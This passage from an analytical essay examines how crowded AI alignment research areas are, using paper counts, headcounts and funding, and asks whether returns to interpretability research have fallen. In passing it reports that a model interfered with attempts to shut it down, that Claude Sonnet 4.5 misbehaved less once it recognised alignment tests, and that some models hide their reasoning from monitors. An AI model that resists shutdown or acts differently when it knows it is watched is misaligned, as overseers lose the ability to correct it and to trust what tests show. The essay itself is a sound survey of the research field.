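| All papers | 4.38 | 5.55 | 27% |

The first three rows are approximate because more than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear institution. Maganur and Kejriwal divided these papers among the groups using hand-checked samples of 50 a year.

A rise of 27% in four years is about 80% a decade, at least four times the pace in science as a whole. AI researchers have more to learn than they did in 2021, but training a large model also takes people to collect data, keep thousands of chips running and test the result. A company may need a hundred people because the project is big, even if each could have learned their part in a few months.

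Company papers had an average of 8.0 authors in 2024, before the adjustment for unclear institutions, but a few very large projects distort that average. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 34, up from about 3 in 2021, so a small number of papers must have had very long author lists. A median would be far less sensitive to them. If an area has 50 papers with four authors each and one report with 300, the mean is 9.8 and the median is 4.

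Companies explain only part of the overall rise, though. Maganur and Kejriwal attribute it mainly to company and mixed papers, but the share of each kind of paper hardly changed, and academic papers account for more than half of the increase in the table. Academic teams may be growing because there is more to know, because experiments have become more demanding, or because researchers add coauthors who can supply computing power, but we can't tell which from author counts.

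Team size also varies by topic. Papers on computational linguistics, which includes much of the work on language models, averaged 6.0 authors, compared with 5.0 in machine learning. An alignment area that studies language models may therefore have larger teams than a more theoretical area of the same age.

Maganur and Kejriwal don't separate alignment papers from the rest. Anyone who does should compare medians for papers from the same type of institution, and separate experiments that need a lot of computing from those that don't. If teams grew even in small academic projects, the burden of knowledge would be a more plausible explanation.

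### How far away is the frontier in alignment?

The time newcomers take to reach the research frontier is a more direct measure than team size, and the length of training programmes gives a rough idea of it. ARENA teaches the programming and machine learning skills that alignment researchers use, and MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project. Both last weeks or months, much less than a doctorate. But many participants arrive with a technical degree or work experience, so the programmes are only the last part of their training.

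Suppose someone takes a four-year mathematics degree, works as a programmer for two years and then completes a three-month training programme. A funder who wants to recruit programmers can reasonably count the training time as three months. If suitable programmers run out and the funder has to start with school-leavers, the training time is more than six years.

Finishing a programme or publishing a first paper also doesn't mean that someone has reached the frontier, because a mentor may have chosen the question, spotted the mistakes and known which earlier results to trust. A better milestone is the first project that a newcomer chooses and runs independently and that other researchers then use. Programmes could record how long past participants take to reach it and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since the strongest applicants might have reached it quickly without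 training.

The path probably varies a lot between areas of alignment. Judging only by the skills involved, I would expect the following:

- A good programmer can start testing how released models behave within weeks, although designing a test that measures the right thing takes longer to learn.
- Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, also requires linear algebra and a working knowledge of how the networks compute. Someone with a technical degree might need a few months.
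- Mathematical theories of how AI systems make decisions can require several years of university mathematics.
- New methods for training large models call for experience with large experiments, which is hard to get outside a well-funded laboratory. Access may hold people back there more than the amount they have to learn.

How much a long training period matters depends on how soon the work has to be useful. Two years of training take up 5% of a 40-year career, but 40% of the available time for someone who thinks the most important alignment work has to happen within five years. That person should favour areas they can enter quickly, even if one that takes longer to enter would offer more over a full career.

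### What a short path means

When newcomers reach the frontier quickly, the area may be young and full of answerable questions. Or it may have built up little knowledge despite steady publication, leaving later researchers nothing solid to learn. Newcomers can publish within months in either case, so a funder can't tell from speed alone which kind of area it is.

One way to tell whether an area can use more researchers is to follow what happens to newcomers' results. If other groups confirm them and use them in new work, the area still has accessible discoveries. If the next paper contradicts them, or nobody can tell whether they were right, another newcomer will mostly add more unresolved results. Such an area may need agreed tests and careful replications before more people would help much.

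References offer another clue. If new papers rely on findings from the same area several years earlier, the area's knowledge is accumulating. But a healthy area may also borrow heavily from outside. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that AI subfields had come to depend less on their own knowledge and more on other disciplines, while their academic influence grew.

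A funder could also run a small forecasting test. It would describe twenty unpublished experiments to researchers with five years in the area and to newcomers with similar general skills, and ask both groups to predict the results. If the experienced researchers do much better, they have learned something newcomers lack. If they do no better, the area may have little cumulative knowledge, or a recent change in the models may have made their experience obsolete. Repeating the test with experiments on older models would help distinguish these explanations.

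Good tools can make training time harder to interpret, because they let newcomers start quickly even in an area where much is already known. In such an area, the questions beginners can answer should get harder over time. If a three-month project today answers a question that would have taken an expert a year in 2023, the quick start is a sign of progress.

Fields that need less training also attract people. Jones assumes that people value a benefit about 10% less for each year they have to wait for it, so a delay of six to eight years cuts the value of a scientific career roughly in half. He expects some people to choose fields with less training, as in the internet boom of the 1990s, when many important ideas needed little technical knowledge at first. The Nobel data fit this because ages rose faster when he compared people within the same field, which suggests that scientists had shifted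 towards fields where they could succeed earlier.

An alignment area that is quick to learn can become crowded before its training time changes. Suppose newcomers need three months to learn the basics and the area grows from 20 people to 200 in a year. The next newcomer will still need only three months, but will be much more likely to choose a question somebody else is already working on.

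## How crowded is alignment research, and in which areas?

Growth from 20 people to 200 in a year should show up in a count of researchers or papers, and several such counts exist for alignment. They show that the field has grown fast and that a few areas account for most of the papers, but they differ on how many people work in it and which area was largest in its early years. Most cover "AI safety", which includes alignment research and work on stopping people from misusing AI systems.

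### Papers at three conferences

One count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year.

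| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, while the conferences grew 4.4-fold. If safety had kept its 2019 share, it would have had about 40 papers in 2026. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025 (5,286), and safety's share there matches its share at the other two conferences, the three conferences will have about 1,400 safety papers in total for 2026.

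Much of this growth coincided with the spread of language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked keywords in 80,814 papers from five AI conferences. They found fewer than 340 papers a year about language models up to 2022 and 3,720 in 2025, a rise of at least elevenfold. Safety papers at the three conferences rose about 15-fold over the same three years. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that major AI topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. They tested a rule for predicting these surges from earlier publication data. Of the topics it flagged, 27% later surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics, so earlier publication data only weakly predicts which area will become crowded next.

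The language model also assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 areas.

| Area | What the papers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a network's internal parts produce its behaviour | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
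| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
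| Agent foundations | Mathematical theories of goals and decisions | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and institutions | 26 |
| Control | Getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Where AI is heading and how to respond | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's effect on biological threats | 3 |
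| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests of their own | 2 |

The four largest areas contain 73% of the papers. Each paper is counted in only one area, so the counts for the smaller areas may be too low. For example, a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model might be counted under interpretability and not among the 34 papers on scheming and deception.

### Growth from outside the safety community

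This count also records which papers' affiliations or acknowledgements name a group on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did. Linked papers therefore rose 30-fold, but papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, which is about 85% of the growth. The search for links missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise 150 to only about 167.

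The list determines who counts as "outside", so a professor who has studied alignment for ten years without a grant from a listed funder is an outsider. But many of the new authors are probably machine learning researchers who took up a safety topic as language models spread.

A safety funder gets a lower return on money spent in areas that outside researchers are already moving into. Suppose a foundation pays for ten papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, while outsiders publish 200. If the foundation stopped paying, the outsiders would probably find most of the same things within a year or so. If it funded ten papers on a topic that outsiders ignore, those might be the only ones. A foundation that looks only at its own grantees will miss this difference.

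Outsiders may also choose topics for reasons the funder doesn't share, such as how easily they can publish. If most of the 200 papers test attacks that no longer work on current models, the area is less crowded than it looks. The three-conference count can't show whether this is the case, because its creators didn't score papers by their relevance to the most serious risks. They found that language models judge such relevance badly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

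A funder may therefore gain more by influencing which topics outsiders choose than by paying for extra papers. If a good dataset or a clearly stated problem drew 5% of the 804 unlinked papers to a neglected question, that would be about 40 papers, more than a quarter of the number the listed organisations and funders supported in 2026. The count's creators also recommend improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work over simply adding papers and people.

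### How many people work on alignment?

In 2022 there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimates that these had grown to about 600 and 500 by 2025. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people each had working on safety. The technical list has 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. Organisations founded since 2023 account for 243 of these FTEs, including 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, 31 at the testing organisation METR and 29 at the interpretability company Goodfire. Most of the increase since 2022 therefore seems to come from new organisations, though some of it may reflect a more complete list.

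Adding up McAleese's table by category gives 122 FTEs in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in language model safety and 190 in a miscellaneous group. There are only 11 each in control and multi-agent alignment, and 8 in agent foundations. But McAleese puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, Anthropic also has teams for control, alignment evaluations and several other topics. Without Anthropic, interpretability has 82 FTEs, the same as language model safety.

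A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the groups on the list, commented that the figure measures only the number of people at AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who work on safety full time but don't describe themselves that way, and many Chinese groups. The commenter put the centre's technical staff at 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese agreed that the total is only a proxy for the size of the field. Another commenter pointed to an overcount, guessing that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed at a Cambridge research centre worked on relevant topics.

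Counting authors gives a very different number. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers on safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose papers in the collection were all about safety, but only 1,233 of these had written more than one. They define safety broadly, and a single paper may take little of an author's time. Even so, if each of the 9,634 had spent three months on safety, that would equal about 400 people working full time for six years, or two thirds of McAleese's count.

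The largest group missing from the count may be inside AI companies. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour through repeated rounds of training and testing. A broad definition of alignment research would include them, but McAleese lists only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. How crowded alignment training is therefore depends on whether the count includes staff who prepare commercial models for release.

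### A misleading rise in papers per person

Dividing the conference papers by McAleese's headcount makes alignment researchers look almost eight times as productive in 2025 as in 2022. There were 48 papers for 300 people in 2022, or 0.16 each, and 744 papers for about 600 people in 2025, or 1.24 each.

The comparison fails because the paper count includes work by people outside safety organisations, whom the headcount omits. When a university group with no safety affiliation publishes its first alignment paper, the ratio of papers to people rises even though nobody at a safety organisation has done anything differently. Outsiders' share of the papers also grew, which distorts the trend more than a constant share would have.

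A rough correction requires the share of each year's papers that had a link to the listed organisations. If 2022 had the same share as 2019 (5 in 9) and 2025 had the same share as 2026 (16%), there were about 27 linked papers in 2022 and 117 in 2025. Linked papers per person would then have risen a little over twofold, from 0.09 to 0.20. But 16% may be too low for 2025. Subtracting the linked papers from 2026 from the total of about 600 across all eight years leaves roughly 450, which is a third of the 1,329 papers from before 2026. If a third of the 2025 papers were linked, the rise would be about 4.6-fold.

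Neither figure measures productivity, because linked papers also have authors whom McAleese didn't count. Some work at universities on a grant from a safety funder. Others took part in MATS, the mentoring programme, which has only 20 FTEs in the headcount but is behind 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation. Researchers may also have started to submit work that they would once have posted on a blog, and the conferences accepted 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

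A fair ratio would follow the same organisations on both sides and divide each paper among its authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) does the second. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, it credits OpenAI with half a paper. This makes its totals about two fifths lower than if it credited every institution with a whole paper.

### What counts as a safety paper?

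*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides a check on the three-conference count. It classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to study how safety research treats race. A language model first picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second pass kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other aim. A model from a different company repeated the second step and agreed on 85% of papers. The number of safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of all papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. These shares are close to those at the three conferences.

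The two counts differ on which area was largest. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring together already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. Much of the difference probably comes from how the counts treat image recognition. Robustness researchers at the time mostly studied image classifiers. Silva puts that work under reliability and counts robustness as safety only for language models and AI agents. Silva's 2020 sample is also very small. The 56% is 19 of 34 papers, so twenty extra papers on image classifiers would have put robustness first.

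Under a still broader definition, a third area is the largest: dealing with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found this in a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, drawn from a search for AI research on safety, robustness or alignment up to November 2023. Much of the work on noise and outliers makes ordinary software more reliable, and the people who did it may never have thought of themselves as alignment researchers.

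The definition of safety can change the estimated size of the field almost fourfold. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's first screen classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where Silva's label matched for 81% of the papers.

Treating safety and ethics as separate fields can also hide people who work on nearly the same question. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent to the people they affect, while safety researchers study interpretability, and both have to explain what an opaque model is doing. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same community, and that a small number of people provided most of the connections between the two. If the groups seldom work together, they may take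 longer to notice that they are duplicating each other's findings.

Shares can also mislead, because an area's share can fall while its number of papers holds steady or grows. Agent foundations had 6 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, but its share fell from 18% of 34 papers to 0.6% of 1,282, and Silva describes it as having almost disappeared. Interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers, while their number of papers rose from 19 to more than 400.

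How crowded an area looks also depends on how finely the field is divided. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another database labelled by a language model, complained that "adversarial robustness" combines several kinds of attack that should have separate labels. Interpretability is one of 17 areas in the three-conference count, but Arb Research divides it into 14 research agendas. If its 657 papers were spread evenly over those agendas, each would have about 47, roughly as many as multi-agent safety has in total.

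### Work that conferences miss

An area with few conference papers may still have many researchers. Policy and governance has only 26 papers in the three-conference count, yet McAleese found about 500 people in non-technical safety work. They mostly write for governments and the public, and machine learning conferences are not a usual venue for reports on regulation.

Arb Research's review includes blog posts and estimates how many people work on each agenda. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so the estimates are rough.

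| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs listed in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into simpler features) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 10 |

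Safeguards has the fewest outputs of these six agendas but one of the largest workforces, so counting outputs would make it look the least crowded. Many of its researchers work for AI companies, which use safeguards in their products and have reasons not to explain them to attackers. Natural abstractions has more outputs with at most a tenth as many people, because a theorist can post an idea online as soon as it is ready.

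Counts of control research depend heavily on where people look. The three conferences accepted 9 control papers over eight years and Silva's data has 2, but Arb Research lists 22 outputs in a single review. Part of the gap comes from the review's wider definition, which includes several sketches of how a company might argue that a system is safe. Counts of research on testing what models can do vary in a similar way. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 34 papers on capability tests, 13 on tests of autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction, while the three conferences accepted 55 papers on dangerous capabilities in eight years.

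Companies also publish results in places that most counts leave out. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards when they counted safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They found 383 papers with an author from one of five AI companies and 795 with an author from one of six American universities. The company papers increasingly focused on alignment training and pre-release testing. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies now keep more of their findings internal, so companies probably do more work on these topics than the count shows.

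An outsider who chooses one of those topics may spend a year on a question that a company has already answered privately. The work could still be useful, because other companies and governments can read it, but it adds less than a reader of the public literature would expect.

Both studies found gaps that don't show up in a list of technical areas. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance. In Silva's data, about 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and none named Black communities. So even a popular area like red-teaming can have few people studying how failures affect particular users. Some of that work is counted as ethics research instead, since Silva usually classifies papers on social bias in language models that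 way.

### Money by area

Funding is harder to count than papers or people. Arb Research names funders for many agendas but gives very few amounts. For example, it lists more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. It also lists $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a group that studies models' values. These amounts are too patchy to show which areas are short of money.

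Acknowledgements show who funded a paper but not how much they gave. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is acknowledged under its old name in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8. An area that Coefficient Giving decides not to fund may therefore have trouble finding other philanthropic money, even if many researchers want to enter it. Company teams don't depend on these grants, and companies rarely publish their budgets for each kind of safety research.

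Headcounts are a poor substitute for budgets because some research costs much more per person. Suppose one area has ten theorists and another has ten people who train large models. Everyone earns $200,000 a year, and the second group also needs $8 million of computing power a year. The second area then receives $10 million a year and the first $2 million, although a headcount would make them look equally neglected.

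### Where the counts agree

Some areas look large or small whichever source one uses, while others change places.

| Area | Three conferences, 2019–2026 (papers) | Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 (papers) | McAleese, 2025 (FTEs) | Arb Research, 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 | 122 | 380–930 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 | no separate figure | 100+ |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 | 11 | 20–25 |
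| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 | 8 | no estimate |
| Control | 9 | 2 | 11 | 5–50 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 | about 500 (all non-technical work) | not covered |

The last column adds up Arb Research's estimates for the agendas in each area. The interpretability total is too high because many researchers work on several of its 14 agendas. The multi-agent total covers the two agendas closest to the conference category.

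Conference papers are most clearly misleading about how crowded control and governance are. Governance has hundreds of people. Control might have five or fifty, and under the logarithmic rule one more person would add ten times as much to a field of five as to a field of fifty. Better information about who works on control would help a newcomer more than another count of its papers.

Agent foundations is small on every available measure, partly because people left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had ten people in the area until it closed its technical research in 2024, and McAleese now lists the institute under advocacy. Adding those ten would more than double the current total of eight. A newcomer should find out why the institute stopped before treating the low headcount as an opportunity.

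Multi-agent safety is also small throughout, and no comparable closure explains its size. Interpretability has about 15 times as many conference papers as multi-agent safety. If the number of papers is proportional to the work already done and returns are logarithmic, interpretability would have to matter about 15 times as much for the next researcher to contribute equally in either area. With square-root returns, it would have to matter only about four times as much. Interpretability is clearly the largest of these technical areas, but whether its size has lowered its returns depends on what its researchers have found.

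## Did returns to mechanistic interpretability fall?

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by July 2025. That month, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's team in the area, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he had once hoped to work out in full how AI models function, but no longer saw a way to do it in time. He thought the area was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although it still needed people. His team publicly changed course that December. In October 2026, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had been studying networks in the wrong way. If that is right, the area may have disappointed people for reasons mostly unrelated to its size.

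### Early doubts

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that other methods would probably work better for nearly every proposed use of interpretability. The main proposed use was catching models that deceive their users, which Segerie thought was far out of reach because researchers struggled to explain even tiny networks. In one attempt to explain a two-layer model, researchers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86% of the model's performance. Segerie also doubted that a complete list of the concepts inside a model would show whether it was dangerous. A part that responds to guns might belong to a weapon, or to a system that warns people about guns.

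Segerie predicted that if Google DeepMind ever found deception in a language model, it would probably do so with ordinary prompts. Nanda's team later investigated a model that blocked attempts to shut it down. The work went much as Segerie expected, and the team never had to look inside the network. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to finish its maths problems. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering.

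*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) compared interpretability to the American space programme, which gave idealistic scientists a way to work on technology that was also used in missiles. Its author thought the effort going into interpretability was far out of proportion to its promise, and suspected that AI companies liked it because it could help them build stronger models. Commenters suggested that it was also popular because it prepares people for ordinary machine learning jobs and because AI companies can easily judge the work. These reasons may explain why people joined the area, but they aren't evidence of how much another researcher would have added.

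Another of Segerie's objections concerned neurons, the small units of a network that each compute one number and pass it on. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. If so, nobody could understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time.

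In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic 2023) introduced a way around this problem, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one understandable concept. Anthropic hoped that the next main obstacle would be engineering rather than science, and the field went on to put more effort into sparse autoencoders than into any other approach.

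### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why the team then gave the method a lower priority. They had mostly judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's internal activity with a given number of features. New designs did better on this measure, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's paper about whether the method would work.

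The autoencoders' remaining errors were large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that the damage is hard to convert accurately into computing power, and that nobody really knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

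The team learned more from tasks with a clear measure of success. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing particular knowledge from a model. They were better for finding things that researchers had not thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the technique was useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it. A technique can have a low marginal return even if the early work on it was worth doing.

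They point to an Anthropic project on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model for future work. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on one pair of prompts to find a steering vector, a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method. The project also counts against Segerie's broader argument, because the obvious alternative is to write tests realistic enough to fool the model, which is very difficult.

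*A Pragmatic Vision* advises interpretability researchers to pick a task on a current model that would show progress towards a safety goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only when those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a limited period (the team aims for two weeks), but should then find a task that tests what they think they have learned. Nanda and colleagues describe full reverse engineering as one bet among several and do not call for an end to it. Their advice depends partly on timing, since they want their work to be useful within about ten years and care most about the possibility that very advanced AI arrives in two to five years.

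They also report that interpretability skills transfer well to neglected problems in other areas. People who have spent years changing a network's internal activity and testing rival explanations can investigate why a model misbehaved, build monitors that use little compute, or look for holes in other people's safety methods. The evidence is a set of successful projects picked out by people with these skills, and nobody has compared them with what other researchers would have achieved on the same problems. If the skills transfer, a researcher can give up reverse engineering without starting over.

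### The case for continuing ambitious work

Researchers can only build tests for problems they have thought of. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a 2021 statement of the area's aims, which included identifying new safety problems and perhaps anticipating problems in models that didn't exist yet. A monitor for one known kind of lie doesn't serve either aim. Wiblin raised a similar worry with Nanda, that if researchers understand 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda answered that no safety method should promise certainty, and that developers should combine several imperfect ones. That answer is weaker if the other methods miss the same problems.

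Reading a model's written reasoning, as Nanda's team did in the shutdown case, may also become less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding a model's internal activity becomes more useful as the model writes down less of its reasoning, but this is as much a reason to pursue practical monitoring as full reverse engineering.

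Part of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao proposed judging features by whether researchers can state exactly when each one becomes active. A team could improve on that measure for years before its work helped with any safety task. Nanda and colleagues think ambitious work should face the same practical tests as other work, and point out that a task can test understanding directly. For example, in one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

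Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher, defends ambitious work on other grounds. He thinks that the field became pessimistic because it misread its early evidence and that networks were never as tangled as they looked.

### What researchers found in neurons in 2026

Cammarata helped to produce the evidence he now rejects. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also found that the famous neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape common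 to both.

He blames most of InceptionV1's confusing neurons on its design and on weak research tools. When he first studied the model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were understandable. After he added later improvements to the design, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were understandable.

Cammarata estimated how many jobs each neuron has in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counted the two signs separately, calling them poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable on its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so we can't treat the rise as a measured improvement. The 90% also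 depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that expanded, but someone else might count two.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Using only these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulations of the neuron's strong activations also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the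 neuron off.

Some of these tests are easier than they sound. Telling a passage about the *Titanic* from random text isn't hard, and telling it from a passage about another ship would be a better test. Bushnaq's point about computing power also applies to the 2.9% rise in loss. If training with a tenth of the computing power raises a model's loss by 12%, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to giving up about 40% of the computing power, which is much smaller than his estimates for autoencoders but not negligible.

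Researchers outside Goodfire had published supporting evidence nine months before Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Outside support matters because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

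*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fired for two otherwise unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and added "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

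They also checked whether facts are spread across too many neurons to interpret. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

A model can be hard to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons are clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to process a piece of text with at most a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The post also reports that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

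Other critics doubt that the findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that people can explain less than one ten-thousandth of what happens inside the best models.

### Four explanations for the disappointment

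Nobody has measured the marginal return to interpretability research, so expectations may have fallen while the return stayed the same. If researchers expect each year of work on autoencoders to bring them 10% closer to understanding a model, and every year brings them 1% closer, they will be disappointed even though their returns haven't diminished. The Google DeepMind team's experience looks more like this than like a decline, because the team learned little even in the first six months, when the method was new.

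Classifiers built from autoencoder features performed poorly on unfamiliar data, and would have done so however many people tested them, so crowding can't explain the weakness. It may explain why the hundredth person added so little, since a few teams were enough to discover the problem. But the excess people were working on one technique. Shone and Dunlap note that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons, so even this popular area had a promising approach with room for more people.

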